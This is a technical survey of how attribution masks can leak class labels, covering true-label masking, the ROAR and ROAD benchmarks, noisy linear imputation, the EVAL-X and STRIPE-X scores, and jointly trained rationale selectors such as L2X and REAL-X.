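Suppose a model's input has two parts, both equal to 1. The score for class 1 is twice the first part minus the second, which gives 1. The score for class 2 is twice the second part, which gives 2, so the model chooses class 2. A mask for class 1 keeps the first part and sets the second to 0. The scores become 2 and 0, and the model chooses class 1. A mask for class 2 keeps only the second part, so the scores become −1 and 2, and the model chooses class 2. The model chooses whichever class the mask is computed for, so if that is always the correct class, the model is always right.

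On CIFAR-10, a 16-layer network classified 91.5% of the unmasked test images correctly. One round of masking raised accuracy to 94.1% and two rounds raised it to 98.2%. Accuracy stayed between 99.8% and 99.9% from the seventh round onward. On CIFAR-100, accuracy first fell from 69.8% to 66.2%, but reached 90.2% after twelve rounds.

One of Lee and Chang's own comparisons casts doubt on their conclusion that their masks filter out the parts of the image that have nothing to do with the label. Of the five network depths they tried, the shallowest was the least accurate on whole images, at 83.3%. After two rounds of masking it was the most accurate, at 99.9%, against 98.2% for the deepest. If the masks were isolating good evidence, one would expect the better classifiers to find more of it. The result is easier to explain if the masks steer the network toward a given answer, because a simple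 network's response to the pixels is closer to the weighted sum in the example, which should make it easier to steer.

In another experiment, Lee and Chang applied the masks to all the training and test images and trained new networks on the masked images. These networks scored between 99.1% and 100% on the masked test images, including one that had scored only 83.3% on ordinary ones. Lee and Chang conclude that the masked images are easy for any network to understand. They may be right, but the masks for the test images were also computed from the correct labels, and if a mask leaves a trace of the label in the image, a new network can learn to use it.

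Using the correct label to compute a mask doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Lee and Chang had removed the bias terms, which are constants added at each layer, from their networks. When they restored these terms, ten rounds of masking lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, the level of guessing. This is probably because each round dims the image. A network of this type without bias terms gives the same answer however dim the image is, but with them, the constants eventually outweigh the image's effect on the answer. Some older attribution methods also steadily lowered accuracy, although they used the same labels.

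In *An XAI-based masking approach to improve classification systems*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2023) train a small additional network to produce a mask for a frozen classifier from an image and its attribution map for the correct class. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.3% to 68.6% on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, it rose from 87.3% to 99.9%. The additional network may have learned to recognize the class from the map there, where the pictures and the classifier are simplest. Apicella and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume correct-class explanations for test images, because nobody knows the correct class of a new image.

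### Measuring leakage on clinical data

A masked input can also score well because the model estimates probabilities more accurately from a few parts than from the whole. Jethani and colleagues tried to measure how much of the excess this explains. They used three clinical tasks: detecting right bundle branch block, a conduction fault, in electrocardiograms (ECGs), grading diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and predicting from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient would return within 30 days.

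They computed attributions for the true label with seven common methods, among them LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, and plotted inclusion curves. On all three datasets, many curves rose above the level for the full input.

They illustrate the danger with an invented patient whose discharge summary says "pt denies chest pain". The full summary supports a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation leaves out the word "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

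To measure estimation error they needed attributions that can't leak, so they changed what SHAP measures. SHAP computes Shapley values, an idea from game theory that scores each part by how much it adds on average to every possible combination of the other parts. Usually "how much it adds" refers to the score of one class. In the new version, SHAP-KL, the value of a set of parts $s$ is

$$v_x(s) = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\big\|\,p(y \mid m(x,s))\big).$$

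The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities for the masked input are from those for the whole input, over all classes and without using any label. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. A part of the input scores high if it helps to reproduce the model's full set of probabilities, including any uncertainty between classes.

Lemma 2 then rules out a true gain for SHAP-KL, so any rise above the full-input level must be estimation error. SHAP-KL rose slightly above that level on the discharge summaries, as did a faster variant, FastSHAP-KL, on the retinal photographs. The methods that used the true label exceeded it by more, and Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage was the main cause.

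The argument seems sound, but SHAP-KL reveals the estimation error only for the parts it selects. A method that uses the label selects different parts, and the model's estimates could be worse on those. A second comparison, with SHAP-S, makes this less worrying. SHAP-S differs from SHAP-KL only in that it values parts by the probability of one class. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, SHAP-S with the true label rose above the full-input level, while SHAP-KL did not.

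Jethani and colleagues also found that their additional model, trained on randomly masked inputs, ranked cases about as well as the original when given full inputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the two models scored 0.997 and 0.997 for the ECGs, 0.951 and 0.947 for the retinal photographs, and 0.774 and 0.775 for the summaries. So the full-input level was not low merely because the additional model had never learned to use whole inputs.

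They then repeated the evaluation with attributions for the predicted class, averaging the log-likelihood over all mask sizes. No group of methods was clearly ahead. The best scores on the ECGs were −0.068 for REAL-X, which also works without a label, and −0.069 for Grad-CAM. On the summaries, LIME and SHAP-S scored −0.614 and SHAP-KL −0.618, with overlapping confidence intervals. We can't tell from these averages whether any curve still rose above the full-input level. All of these results are log-likelihoods, so part of the excess with true labels may come from greater confidence in answers that were already right.

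### Video questions with the distracting frames removed

The same issue arises with recent models that answer multiple-choice questions about a video. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) computed approximate Shapley values for every frame and word in the model's input, then removed the parts with negative values and asked the question again. Removing frames with negative values raised accuracy in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. VideoLLaMA2 went from 27% to 49% on LVBench, a set of questions about very long videos. VideoLLaMA3, the strongest model, went from 70% to 82% on EgoSchema, which uses first-person videos, after losing 35% of its frames on average. Each dataset contributed only 50 or 60 questions, so one question is worth about two percentage points.

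The values measure how each frame affects the score of the correct option. Pollard and Wray say so in their definitions and again in their limitations, where they contrast this with using the answer the model generates. A frame with a negative value therefore lowered the correct answer's score, and masks based on these values are also true-label masks. Pollard and Wray present the exercise as a way to see how high accuracy might go, and they infer that better ways of choosing frames should be a priority for future models. Such methods would have to find the harmful frames without knowing the answer, and the experiment doesn't show that this is possible.

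It is also unclear whether the removed frames were distracting in any ordinary sense. Pollard and Wray asked Google's Gemini model to rank the frames by their importance for the question, and its ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking by size of Shapley value. In one example, the answer was the jack of spades, and the frame that showed the card had a Shapley value close to zero.

A second kind of leak appeared when Pollard and Wray removed words. They allowed blanks in the correct option but not in the wrong ones, since deleting the wrong options would have made the questions trivial. Blanking the correct option's helpful words, which should lower accuracy, raised it in 14 of 24 comparisons. For LLaVA-Video on MVBench, a collection of short clips, blanking the harmful words added 8 points and blanking the helpful ones added 7. Pollard and Wray suggest that the option with blanks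 stands out and the model exploits this. The figures for masking all kinds of input together also deserve caution, because they are identical in every case to those for masking the answer text alone.

### Learning to explain without the answer

A system might get some of the benefit without being given the label. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a general framework for improving the performance of classifiers*, propose training a separate module to predict, from the input alone, the explanation for the correct class. A simple classifier then combines this prediction with the original model's output. They report no experiments, but they cite related systems, including one that detects orca calls in underwater recordings and uses a relevance map as a mask.

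The proposal became a working system in IMPACTX, which Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACTX*, trained in two stages. They first trained an ordinary classifier and computed SHAP maps for the correct class of every training image. Then they froze the part of the classifier that extracts features and added a second branch. An encoder in this branch turns the image $x$ into a short code $z$, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the SHAP map $r$ from the code. A new final classifier $C$ receives both the frozen features $m$ and the code. The training loss is

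$$\mathcal L = \text{CE}\big(y,\, C(m, z)\big) + \lambda\,\text{MSE}\big(r,\, D(z)\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy of the classification, $D$ is the decoder, MSE is the mean squared error of the reconstructed map and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

IMPACTX uses the correct label only in training, as any classifier does. For a new image, it computes the features, the code and the map from the image, so it can't leak the answer on the test set. Apicella and colleagues tested it with LeNet-5, MobileNet and EfficientNet-B2 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and report better performance in every combination.

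The cause of the improvement is less certain. The SHAP maps come from the same training images and the same classifier, so they add no new data. They may still help by training the second branch to identify the relevant parts of an image. But the baseline is the same system without the second branch, and that branch's encoder is nearly a copy of the original network, so some of the improvement could come from having two networks instead of one. A fairer control would keep both branches and set $\lambda$ to zero, so that the encoder is trained without explanations. Apicella and colleagues searched values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 1.4, which excludes this case. They also compare IMPACTX with two earlier systems that have an additional branch and are closer to it in size than the baseline is.

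IMPACTX also discards none of the image. Its classifier receives the code in addition to features from the whole image. Its results therefore support the idea that explanations can help train a better classifier, whereas MUPAX claims that an unchanged model does better with less input.

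## Masks whose shape reveals the class

A mask can reveal the class even when it was made without using the correct answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) considers a model that classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A reasonable attribution method gives the object's pixels the highest scores. Blacking out those pixels removes the object but leaves a hole in its place. A new model trained on such pictures can answer correctly from the position of the hole, although the visible pixels show only background.

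The same thing can happen when the researcher keeps the high-scoring pixels and deletes the rest. Suppose the deleted pixels always come from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained model can then identify the class by which end is missing. The attribution map gets the best possible score for masked accuracy, even though it doesn't show which pixels matter.

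Suppose a selector in the two-cue example has access to both cues, and keeps cue $A$ when $A$ shows 1 and cue $B$ when $A$ shows 0. A predictor that has learned this rule predicts 1 when it receives $A$ and 0 when it receives $B$, without using the cue's value. It is right whenever $A$ is right, which is 80% of the time. In half of all cases it receives only $B$, which agrees with the label 60% of the time, but it is still right in 80% of those cases.

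Someone who studied these masks might conclude that $B$ is as good as $A$. Encoding misleads by making a small or weak part of the input look sufficient. But by the data processing argument, an input-only mask cannot make a predictor more accurate than the ideal predictor that sees the whole input, which also scores 80% here.

### Why retraining makes the mask readable

A frozen model has not been trained on images with holes, so it has not learned how the holes' positions relate to the class. In the remove-and-retrain benchmark, ROAR, the model trains on labeled images with the same kind of holes as the test images, so it can learn any regular connection between hole and class.

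Retraining was meant to solve a different problem: masked images look unfamiliar to a network trained on whole ones. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, a standard network, ResNet-50, classified 76.68% of whole ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5% once a random 90% of the pixels were replaced by the average color. Networks trained from scratch on pictures masked this way reached 63.53%. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures, since much of the information was still there.

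A small artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, illustrates the same point. The features were removed in a deliberately backward order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as the useless features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the useless features, 75% of the total, were gone and removal of the informative ones began.

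On real images, several popular attribution methods did worse than random removal when tested with retrained networks. In this test, the better a method is, the more accuracy falls when its top-rated pixels are removed. After the removal of 90% of ImageNet pixels, accuracy was 66.75% with plain gradients, 68.20% with integrated gradients and 70.38% with guided backpropagation, compared with 63.53% for random removal. A variant that averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image lowered accuracy to 11.09%.

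The popular methods may fail to find the important pixels, or their masks may reveal the class to the retrained network. Results on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species, give some support to the second explanation. Networks trained on whole photographs reached 66.65% accuracy. When a smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked the pixels, networks given only the highest-ranked tenth reached 65.36%, and networks given only the lowest-ranked tenth reached 64.54%. Networks given a random tenth reached about 38%.

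If only the pixels' values counted, it would be surprising for the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels to give almost the same accuracy, and almost as high an accuracy as the whole picture. The shape of the mask may therefore be revealing the class. But the scores are signed, so the lowest tenth contains the pixels that count most strongly against the class, and those may lie on the bird too. The accuracies alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They are consistent with the limit for input-only masks, since on all three datasets in the benchmark, no retrained network scored higher with masked images than the networks trained on whole ones.

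### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues split the result of such a test into parts. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after removal and filling. The accuracy of a retrained model depends on $I(x';C)$, the information that the filled picture gives about the class. We can add up what the picture and the mask together reveal about the class in two orders, starting with either one:

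$$I(x';C) + I(C;M \mid x') = I(C;M) + I(C;x' \mid M).$$

Rearranging gives their decomposition:

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}.$$

The test is meant to measure feature information, which is what the pixel values add about the class once the mask is known. Mask information is what the shape of the mask reveals about the class by itself. The mitigator is what the mask would still reveal about the class to someone who has the filled picture. If the holes are easy to see, the picture already reveals the mask, so the mitigator is zero and all the mask information counts toward the outcome.

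In one example, an object is equally likely to be on the left or right of an image, the class is the side it is on, and the mask blacks it out. The background gives no clue to the side, so the feature information is zero. The mask information is one bit, which is enough to distinguish two equally likely sides. Because the hole is visible, the mitigator is zero and the outcome is one bit, which means perfect accuracy. If someone fills the hole so well that nobody can find it, the mask information is still one bit, but the mitigator is also one bit, so the outcome is zero.

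The selector that keeps $A$ when $A$ shows 1 and keeps $B$ otherwise gives about 0.29 bits of information. The choice of cue provides 0.28 bits, and the value of the kept cue provides 0.01 bits.

Information is a reasonable proxy for accuracy here, although neither determines the other exactly. For example, with two equally common classes, half a bit of information about the class puts the best possible accuracy between 75% and 89%.

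Rong and colleagues measured how much class information masks carry in practice by training a network on masks alone. They used eight attribution methods to compute masks for a ResNet-18 that classified about 85% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They then trained a new network on only the pattern of ones and zeros, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the best masks, which came from smoothed integrated gradients. The same kind of method gave the odd results on Birdsnap.

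They then tested whether a small three-layer network could find the mask in the filled picture by classifying each pixel as original or filling. With a fixed filling value, it made almost no errors. So the mitigator is close to zero, and nearly all the class information in the mask passes into the test result.

A mask that follows the edge of a ship is a crude drawing of a ship, and a network can recognize drawings, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that attribution methods encode the class in some hidden way. If the masks are computed for the class that the first network predicts, the second network may also be recovering that prediction, which is right 85% of the time. In either case the information comes from the image, but a retrained model can use it even if the kept pixels aren't good evidence for the class.

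### Filling the holes so that they don't show

Since the mask often does carry class information, Rong and colleagues try to keep the retrained model from seeing it. Their method, noisy linear imputation, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbors}) + \tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbors}).$$

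The weights add up to 1, and direct neighbors count twice as much as diagonal ones. Where neighboring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so the method solves them together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to detect pixels that are exact averages. The method works because neighboring pixels are similar, with a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbors on CIFAR-10.

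The small network was much worse at telling filled pixels from original ones after this treatment. Retrained classifiers also became less accurate. When the tenth of the pixels ranked most important by smoothed integrated gradients was removed, accuracy was 74.9% with a fixed filling value and 69.7% with noisy linear imputation. The linear filling is closer to the original picture than a flat color is, which would be expected to raise accuracy, so the drop most likely occurred because the classifier could no longer use the shape of the mask.

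The effect on rankings was larger. Researchers can remove either the most important or the least important pixels first. A good method makes accuracy fall quickly in the first order and keeps it high in the second. With a fixed filling value and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01, so they did not agree on which methods were better. Smoothed integrated gradients came last among four related methods in one order and first in the other. Leakage explains the disagreement, because a mask that reveals the class keeps accuracy high in both orders, which counts against a method in the first and in its favor in the second. With noisy linear imputation, the correlation rose to 0.61.

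The new filling also made retraining less necessary. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend noisy linear imputation with a frozen model, which they call ROAD ("remove and debias"). Evaluating one attribution method with ROAD took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

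Results on Food-101, a set of larger photographs of dishes, are less encouraging. With retraining, agreement between the two removal orders improved from −0.26 to 0.26. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods scored so close together on this dataset that small differences could reverse their order. Even if this explains the drop, the CIFAR-10 results are still the main evidence that ROAD gives consistent rankings without retraining.

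None of the published CIFAR-10 accuracies for the smoothed methods exceeded the network's 84.5% on whole images. The highest was 82.2%. Masks that reveal the class did make small parts of the picture look nearly sufficient. With only the top tenth of the pixels kept and the rest filled with a fixed value, a retrained network scored 76.9%, while the frozen network scored 46.7% on the same kind of input. A gain like the one reported for MUPAX, which tests a frozen network, is therefore unlikely to come from a network that has learned to read masks.

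### Disputes about the debiased test

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, question whether hiding the holes is enough, arguing that deleting pixels, with either kind of filling, often fails to remove the information. Suppose two pictures differ clearly in several pixels. A classifier can tell them apart as long as any one of those pixels remains, so accuracy stays high until the last one is deleted. Two attribution methods that rank these pixels in opposite orders then get the same score, although one may describe the difference much better.

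Their alternative shifts the whole picture slightly in the direction opposite to its attribution map, so that all the important features fade together. This also leaks information, because a retrained model can recognize traces of the map in the shifted picture. Park and colleagues remove these traces with a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy pictures into natural-looking ones. They also note that noisy linear imputation relies on properties of images, which limits ROAD to vision. In a table of blood tests, for example, a missing value need not resemble the entries next to it.

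Researchers still use ROAD in 2026, but a recent test shows another weakness. Blurring attribution maps, which improved ROAR scores for Song and colleagues, also improved ROAD scores. A Gaussian blur improved them in 78 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads the highest values to neighboring pixels did so in 76 of 81.

The cause appears to be the layout of the deleted pixels. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half of the pixels were deleted at random, but only 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Scattered gaps leave most of a picture's structure intact, while a rectangle can remove the whole bird. Blurring a map makes its mask more like the rectangle. Song and colleagues rightly treat this as a different fault from class information in the mask, since a random rectangle contains no information about the class. They advise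 against ranking methods by ROAR or ROAD scores alone, though not against using either test, and suggest reporting how smooth the masks are alongside the scores.

With image masks, the leak might come only from outlines. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, tested this with data that have no outlines. Their inputs are short rows of independent values that feed three kinds of logic gate: AND, which is true if all its inputs are true; OR, if at least one is; and XOR, if exactly one is. Another block of inputs does not affect the answer. Because the rows are so short, Schwenke and Atzmueller could list every possible input and work out which values are needed for each answer. They concentrated on networks that reached 100% accuracy on unseen test cases.

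One study scored inputs with 12 attribution methods, masked the low-scoring inputs and retrained the networks. Every method sometimes scored a needed input below an irrelevant one. The retrained networks were still more accurate than logical deduction from the remaining inputs would allow. Part of this surplus comes from guessing the likelier answer. If some inputs of an AND gate are hidden, for instance, "false" is usually the better guess. Correcting for such guesses removed most of the surplus when the final gate was AND or OR, but a large surplus remained for XOR.

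In a second, more direct check, Schwenke and Atzmueller looked for pairs of masked inputs that match in every relevant position but that the retrained network correctly assigns to different classes. Suppose a mask hides both inputs of an XOR gate and keeps an irrelevant third input only when the gate is true. The presence of the third input then reveals the gate's output, even though its value is unrelated to the gate. Several methods rarely produced such pairs on the simplest data, but every method produced them consistently on the most complex XOR data, where each input could take four values.

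The order of the scores can carry class information even when there is no shape to recognize. Schwenke and Atzmueller do not identify the cause, which could be the attribution methods, the networks, or the attempt to compress a logical relation into one number per input. Their datasets are tiny and artificial, so we can't infer how common the effect is elsewhere. Replacing the discarded inputs with an average of their neighbors would not help here, because independent inputs carry no information about one another.

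### A definition of encoding

These cases differ a good deal on the surface, and Puli and colleagues give a definition that covers all masks computed from the input alone. Let $e(x)$ be the set of parts that the selector keeps for input $x$. For a particular set $v$, let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector keeps exactly $v$, and 0 otherwise. The selector encodes if, with more than zero probability, it produces a set $v$ with values $a$ for which

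$$Y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a.$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of", so someone who already knows the values of the kept parts would learn more about the label from knowing that the selector chose those parts.

Puli and colleagues prove that a mask's shape reveals the class only if the visible values leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose these parts, and the selector's choice changes the probabilities of the label.

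The selector in the two-cue example meets both conditions when it keeps $B$. If $B$ shows 1, that value alone gives label 1 a probability of 60%. But the selector keeps $B$ only when $A$ shows 0, and knowing this lowers the probability to 27%. There is no encoding when the selector keeps $A$. It does so exactly when $A$ shows 1, so knowing that it kept $A$ adds nothing to seeing the value, and the probability of label 1 is 80% either way.

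If a selector doesn't encode, then

$$P(Y \mid \text{mask and kept values}) = P(Y \mid \text{kept values}).$$

Puli and colleagues call this the "what you see is what you get" property. A doctor who receives such an explanation can take the highlighted findings at face value, without wondering why the software chose them. The mask can still vary between patients, either with something unrelated to the label or with findings that the explanation itself shows.

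An explanation can mislead when the choice of what to show depends on an informative input that stays hidden. Suppose a selector explains the predicted risk of death for patients with chest pain, and its choice depends on troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when the heart is injured. It shows a heart scan when troponin is abnormal and a chest X-ray when troponin is normal. Both choices are sensible, but the explanation never shows the troponin value. The doctor can't see why the heart scan matters for one patient and the X-ray for another, and may conclude that troponin is irrelevant.

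A selector can also encode the class by keeping a word whose meaning is misleading. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", the verdict on the movie is in the last two words. A selector could use them to classify the review as negative and then keep only "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a negative review in general. The word points to the correct answer even though it describes the day rather than the movie.

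The definition doesn't cover masks computed from the correct label, which Puli and colleagues leave to future work.

### A score that penalizes encoding

ROAR can't detect the kind of encoding in the troponin example. In the earlier example with three coin flips, $c$ decides whether the label copies $a$ or $b$. A selector that reads $c$ but keeps only the coin the label copies gets the best possible ROAR score, because once that coin is removed, the other two contain no information about the label. ROAR therefore gives the same score to this selector as to one that also keeps $c$.

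A score called EVAL-X does better. Like the clinical tests of Jethani and colleagues, it relies on a model trained on randomly masked inputs:

$$\text{EVAL-X} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y \mid x_v = a)\big].$$

Puli and colleagues prove that a selector with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. However, an encoding selector can score higher than a non-encoding selector that isn't the best. In the two-cue example, always keeping $A$ scores −0.50, the encoding selector scores −0.59 and always keeping $B$ scores −0.67, in natural logarithms. This matters because people usually want short explanations, and a limit on length can put the highest score out of reach.

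Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v; Y \mid x_v = a)\big].$$

The expectation in the second term measures how much the choice of parts reveals about the label beyond the visible values. It is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. The weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily the score penalizes encoding, and Puli and colleagues use 20. With this weight, the encoding selector's score in the two-cue example drops from −0.59 to about −2.4, while the scores of the two fixed masks don't change.

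A selector that doesn't encode can never score below the value for guessing from the class frequencies alone, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes. Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ pushes an encoding selector's score below this threshold. A score below it is therefore a sign of encoding, even with no other explanation to compare against.

They tested the scores on pictures assembled from patches. A color in each picture determines which of two animal photographs sets the label, "dog" or "cat". Higher values are better in every column.

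| What the mask keeps | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color and the animal that counts | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that counts (encodes) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch that supports the likely class (encodes) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the class (encodes) | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

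ROAR gives two of the encoding masks the top score. EVAL-X scores the same two above the mask that always keeps one animal. Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding masks below both non-encoding masks, and below −0.69.

Puli and colleagues then applied STRIPE-X to explanations from Llama 3, a language model. They wrote reviews that began "My day was … and the movie was …", with an adjective in each gap. Some ended with "that is it" and others with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", so the ending determined which adjective described the movie. They asked Llama 3 to judge the sentiment and pick out the words that mattered, and explicitly told it to include every word on which it had based its selection.

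The explanations scored −2.78, far below the threshold. For a review that described the day as resplendent and the movie as hollow, Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When the ending was changed so that "resplendent" described the movie, it selected only "resplendent". In more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the movie but left out the sentence that showed which adjective that was.

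Many people would probably make the same selections. But a smaller model trained on such explanations could learn that only the adjectives matter, and would then have no basis for choosing which adjective to use. The experiment used one artificial type of review and scored only the five most common selections, so it doesn't show how often language models encode the class in their selections from ordinary text.

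Both terms of the score also depend on trained models, and the large weight on the encoding term magnifies any error in it. With $\alpha = 20$, overestimating that term by 0.02 lowers STRIPE-X by 0.4, which would push the mask that always keeps the same animal below the threshold.

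## Selectors trained together with their predictor

Most of the masks discussed so far came from attribution methods applied to a finished classifier. Researchers can instead train a selector and a predictor together for accuracy, so the predictor learns from masked inputs from the start. But this training also rewards the two networks for using the choice of which parts to keep as a signal for the label.

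### Learning to pick a few words

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design for text. Its main data were about 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for aspects such as appearance and smell. A selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of being kept, and a predictor estimates the rating from the kept words alone. The selector learns without labels showing which words to keep. In one review that gave a beer five stars for its look, the words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" are enough to explain the rating. Researchers call such an excerpt a rationale.

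For a review $x$ with rating $y$ and a mask $s$ of ones and zeros, the cost is

$$\|\text{pred}(x, s) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t s_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |s_t - s_{t-1}|.$$

The first term penalizes wrong ratings, and the second penalizes every kept word. The third penalizes every switch between keeping and dropping, which favors phrases. In the middle of a review, keeping six consecutive words adds a penalty of $6\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, while keeping six scattered words adds $6\lambda_1 + 12\lambda_2$.

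The selector either keeps or drops each word, so the loss doesn't change smoothly with the mask. Lei and colleagues therefore sample a few masks for each review and make those with lower loss more probable. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) notes that the gradient estimated this way can vary greatly between samples because there are so many possible masks.

A jointly trained selector can find relevant text. Annotators had marked which sentences in about 1,000 reviews concern which aspect. When the selector kept 14% of the text to predict the rating for appearance, 96.3% of the words it kept came from sentences marked as being about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model based on attention weights.

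Later methods extended the idea to images and tables. L2X, from *Learning to Explain* (2018), keeps the same number of parts for every input and, during training, uses a smooth approximation of the yes-or-no choice to keep each part. It is meant to explain an existing model, so its predictor learns to match that model's outputs, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. INVASE lets the number of parts vary and penalizes each part it keeps. It also trains a second predictor on whole inputs, as a baseline that makes the selector's training more stable.

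In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues write the shared objective as

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda R(s)\big],$$

where $q_{\text{pred}}$ is the predictor's probability for the correct label and $R(s)$ grows with the number of parts kept. L2X has a fixed limit in place of the penalty. The label enters only in training, so the pair can't beat an ideal classifier that has the whole input.

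### Why a code scores better

In the two-cue example, cue $A$ agrees with the label 80% of the time and cue $B$ 60%. Suppose each kept cue costs $\lambda = 0.1$. Always keeping $A$ looks like the natural solution, but another rule scores better:

| Selector's rule | Average cues kept | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep A | 1 | 80% | −0.500 | −0.600 |
| Keep B if A shows 1, otherwise keep nothing | 0.5 | 80% | −0.494 | −0.544 |

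Under the second rule, the predictor learns that $A$ is 0 when the mask is empty and 1 when the mask includes $B$. It can therefore always recover the value of $A$, and half of the time it also receives $B$. The penalty is half as large and the log-likelihood is slightly higher. Yet the mask never includes $A$, so anyone who took these masks as explanations would conclude that only $B$ matters.

Jethani and colleagues prove a general version. If the input determines the label and there are no more classes than input features, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. The selector can classify the input itself and assign each class its own feature, so the predictor can infer the class from which feature was kept. Keeping more features would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

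For handwritten digits, the selector can encode the label in the position of the pixel it keeps, using one position for every 0 and another for every 1. L2X's accuracy of 96.0% from a single pixel depends on such a code. When the label is uncertain, the mask can also encode degrees of probability. A 784-pixel image allows 784 masks that keep one pixel and 306,936 that keep two.

### Features that decide which others matter

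A code can also carry only part of the information about the label, while the kept values supply most of it. In the earlier example with three coin flips, where $c$ decides whether the label copies $a$ or $b$, a jointly trained selector can leave out $c$ because the predictor can infer it from which of the other two coins it receives. This avoids one penalty without reducing accuracy.

Jethani and colleagues call $c$ a control flow feature. They prove that the joint objective favors omitting such features whenever each branch of the rule uses a different set of inputs, even if the sets overlap. Their test data have eleven random features, and the sign of the eleventh determines which of two formulas sets the probability of the label, so the eleventh feature matters in every case. Across three such datasets, L2X kept it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

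The theorem implies that the feature should never appear. Jethani and colleagues attribute its occasional appearance to incomplete training in INVASE and to spare places in L2X's fixed quota. Imperfect training may therefore make an explanation look more complete than it would if the objective were fully optimized.

### Training the predictor on random masks

The remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose, REAL-X, separates the two tasks. The predictor trains on random masks $r$, which keep or drop each part by the toss of a coin. The selector then learns to choose masks $s$ that work well with this predictor:

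$$\max_{\text{pred}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\big], \qquad \max_{\text{sel}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda R(s)\big].$$

The predictor can't learn a code because its masks are random. In the two-cue example, it follows $B$ when it receives only $B$ and guesses when it receives nothing. The code in the table would then score 55% instead of 80%, and the selector would have to show $A$ to do better.

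EVAL-X uses the same kind of predictor to check other methods independently. It receives the masks from the method under test, and its accuracy is then compared with that of the method's own predictor. BASE-X is a control that trains its selector as REAL-X does, but jointly with the predictor. The results for the digits follow.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 97.8% | – |
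| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. BASE-X marked some 1s and 7s by keeping few or no pixels, while INVASE selected mostly the same pixels for every digit.

On chest X-rays, the task was to distinguish enlarged hearts from normal ones, and guessing would give about 50% accuracy. L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X's was 74.3% and 51.7%. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

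Accuracy drops much less for partial codes. On the first synthetic dataset, INVASE's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 66.8% and REAL-X's from 70.1% to 68.6%. Accuracy can therefore fall only modestly even when the selector omits a feature that matters in every case.

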